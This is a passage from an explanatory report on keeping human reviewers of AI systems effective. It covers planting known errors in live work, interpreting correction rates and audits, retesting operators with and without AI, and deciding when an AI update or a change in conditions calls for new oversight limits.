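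The work can also become discouraging. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 students. Each tutor had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their feedback made any difference. Faas and colleagues used the feedback only once, in week 9, to revise the assistant's instructions. The tutors brought up the task less and less at the weekly meetings.

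In week 9 the researchers also added features to the tutors' software, including a filter for choosing which conversations to review. The tutors liked the filter because it made the work less monotonous, but most still wanted to know whether their feedback mattered. The study didn't measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors missed, so it can't show whether bored tutors were worse reviewers. But it suggests that organisations should tell reviewers what effect their corrections had.

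### Planting errors in live work

The most direct way to find out whether operators still catch errors is to plant some in their normal work. Airports do this with threat image projection, which works as follows:

1. The X-ray machine selects a picture of a gun, knife or bomb from a library and blends it into the image of a real passenger's bag. Some systems show an image of an entirely invented bag instead.
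2. The screener, who doesn't know which images are artificial, clears the bag or stops it.
3. If the screener stops the bag, the machine reveals that the threat was artificial, so nobody searches the passenger for a gun that isn't there. The screener then checks the real bag. If the screener clears it, the machine reports the miss.
4. The machine records the result under the screener's name, and supervisors use these records to decide who needs more training.

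Showing screeners pictures of threats from a library during their real shifts measures how they perform with real queues. It also makes threats less rare, which should reduce the prevalence effect. But screeners may come to recognise the pictures, and a good score on familiar guns is weak evidence that they would spot a new kind of weapon. The library therefore needs regular additions.

To test how well people supervise an AI system, the organisation has to plant the AI's mistake as well as the hazard. If airport software draws boxes around suspected weapons, the planted gun has to appear without a box. Similarly, the planted bleeds in the hospital's trial were on scans that the software had marked clear.

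Supervisors also need enough planted errors before they judge anyone. Suppose a good operator catches 90% of them and the supervisor wants to know when someone's rate has fallen to 80%:

| Planted errors per operator | Supervisor steps in after | Good operators wrongly flagged | Weakened operators overlooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 misses | 13% | 41% |
| 100 | 15 misses | 7% | 8% |

If each operator meets 20 planted errors a month, one month's results are too unreliable for decisions about individuals. The organisation can check the limit itself much sooner by combining the results of everyone on the rota.

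Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an operator who misses a planted error could be given a break, a different task or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that a measure can stop being useful once people try to score well on it. A screener who stopped every bag would catch every planted gun, so supervisors have to count false alarms too.

### Correction rates and incident reports

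Many organisations already record how often operators override or correct the AI system, which costs much less than planting errors. The difficulty is that the same correction rate can be good or bad news. Suppose an AI system makes 200 errors in 10,000 cases, and reviewers correct 180 of them. A year later they correct only 90:

| | AI errors | Corrected | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 200 | 180 | 20 |
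| A year later, if the AI makes half as many errors | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| A year later, if reviewers catch half as many | 200 | 90 | 110 |

To find out which has happened, the organisation can ask an independent expert to check a random sample of the outputs that reviewers accepted. The chance of finding no errors in a sample of 300 would be 74% if the AI had improved, but less than 4% if the reviewers had got worse. The sample has to be random because outputs that reviewers choose themselves, as the tutors did with their filter, may contain more or fewer errors than the rest.

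When mistakes could be serious, an organisation may check every output at first. In a later study of eye screening in Thailand, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, retina specialists reviewed every image from 7,651 patients as a safety measure. Their reviews also gave the researchers a record of the system's results in real clinics.

Mitchell and colleagues propose other signs that can suggest where to look for problems. Reviewers may spend less time on each decision while approving the same share, stop taking longer over complicated work, or fail to ask for more information when the stakes are higher. Each sign can have a harmless cause, such as practice making reviewers faster, so it is only a reason to plant some errors or audit a sample.

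A correction rate also depends on reviewers agreeing about what counts as an error. The tutors sometimes gave contradictory feedback on similar conversations and asked for a shared standard. Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can supply one, and that someone in charge has to decide how the AI should behave. Until someone does, tutors may disagree about whether an answer is acceptable or a missed error.

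Incident reports add detail that rates leave out, such as what was on the screen and what else the operator was doing, and they are a good way to find errors that nobody expected. They are a poor way to estimate the miss rate, because people can only report errors that somebody noticed, and a rise in reports may mean only that staff have become more willing to send them.

When an incident occurs, the organisation can compare it with the five parts of the original claim: the operator, the signal, the action, the time budget and the conditions. If the hospital's limit is six scans ahead in the queue and a radiologist misses a bleed with 11 ahead, the hospital needs to find out why the queue exceeded the limit. If there were four ahead, the miss is evidence against the limit. One such miss doesn't disprove a claim that radiologists catch 90% of these bleeds, but the hospital should add the scan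 to its planted errors and see whether other radiologists miss it.

### Retesting operators

Results from daily work are often too sparse to show whether one person has lost skill. The 19 Polish doctors did about 42 colonoscopies each in the three months before AI was introduced. Researchers would need about 825 colonoscopies by a single doctor from before the introduction and 825 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that doctor's rate from 28.4% to 22.4%. At 42 every three months, one doctor would take nearly ten years to do that many.

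A periodic test on cases with known answers is much quicker, because every case can contain something to find. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study published under the same title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately. The two results can point to different problems:

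| Result of the retest | Likely problem | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Worse without AI, unchanged with it | Less practice at the unaided task | Regular work or simulation with the AI switched off |
| Unchanged without AI, worse with it | Too much trust in the AI, or a change in its errors | Practice on the AI's actual mistakes, or a new limit |
| Worse both with and without AI | Fatigue, workload or a general loss of skill | A lower caseload first, then another test |

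It isn't always dangerous when people get worse at working without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues point out that when a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and give more attention to other parts. An endoscopist might spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this unsafe only if the organisation fails to preserve the skills people need when the AI is off or wrong. For the head-scan software, those skills include finding a bleed on a scan that the software has marked clear, so the hospital needs to maintain them.

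Each retest needs new cases, or staff will remember the answers. Retests also measure how people perform when they know they are being tested, so planted errors in live work are still needed even after a good result.

### When to set a new limit

Waiting for the next scheduled retest can leave a wrong limit in place for months. The organisation should therefore decide before launch which events will trigger a review:

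| Event | What may no longer hold | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A new group of operators, or lower entry requirements | The trial's operators represent the current ones | Test the new group |
| A new site, a longer shift or a higher caseload | The trial's conditions match the work | Repeat the trial under the new conditions |
| An update to the AI, its instructions or its interface | The planted errors resemble the AI's current errors | Compare the versions, then test operators on the new errors |
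| A new use, or fewer approval steps | The operator receives the same signals and has time to act | Rewrite the claim and test it |
| Operators catch fewer planted errors than a level set in advance | The miss rate is within the limit | Lower the limit while looking for the cause |
| A serious miss within the stated limit | The claim covers this kind of error | Plant similar errors and test more operators |

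Updates are the easiest of these events to overlook, because a better AI system seems to need less checking. Yet an update that reduces the number of errors can raise the operators' miss rate. The reason is that developers may fix the obvious errors first, and operators were already catching most of those. Suppose operators miss 4% of obvious errors and 50% of subtle ones, and their abilities don't change (the figures, for 10,000 cases, are invented):

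| Version | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Total AI errors | Missed by operators | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 150 | 50 | 200 | 31 | 16% |
| Update A | 25 | 50 | 75 | 26 | 35% |
| Update B | 25 | 80 | 105 | 41 | 39% |

Update A is an improvement because fewer errors get past the operators, even though the miss rate has more than doubled. Update B nearly halves the AI's errors, but a third more errors get past the operators. A developer who tested only the AI would call both updates safer. The prevalence effect could make both results worse, because operators would see errors less often.

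An update can also make operators' experience misleading. Radiologists who have learned that the software misses bleeds near the base of the skull will look there first. If an update fixes that weakness but creates another elsewhere, they may keep looking in the wrong place.

Developers can't run a full trial after every small update, so they first need to work out which updates require one. They can run the old and new versions on the same archived cases and sort the errors into fixed, remaining and new. If there are no new errors and the remaining ones are no harder to spot on average than before, a small check with operators may be enough. If the update introduces new errors or leaves mostly subtle ones, the developer should plant those errors in a new trial. The archive also has to be large enough to contain rare errors, or the comparison will make a risky update look harmless.

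While that trial is under way, the hospital can keep the old version, or install the new one with a second reader and a shorter queue. A company that updates a coding agent every week can't hold a six-week trial for each version. It could release the weekly versions with tighter restrictions on what the agent may do unsupervised, and relax those restrictions only for a version it has tested with operators.
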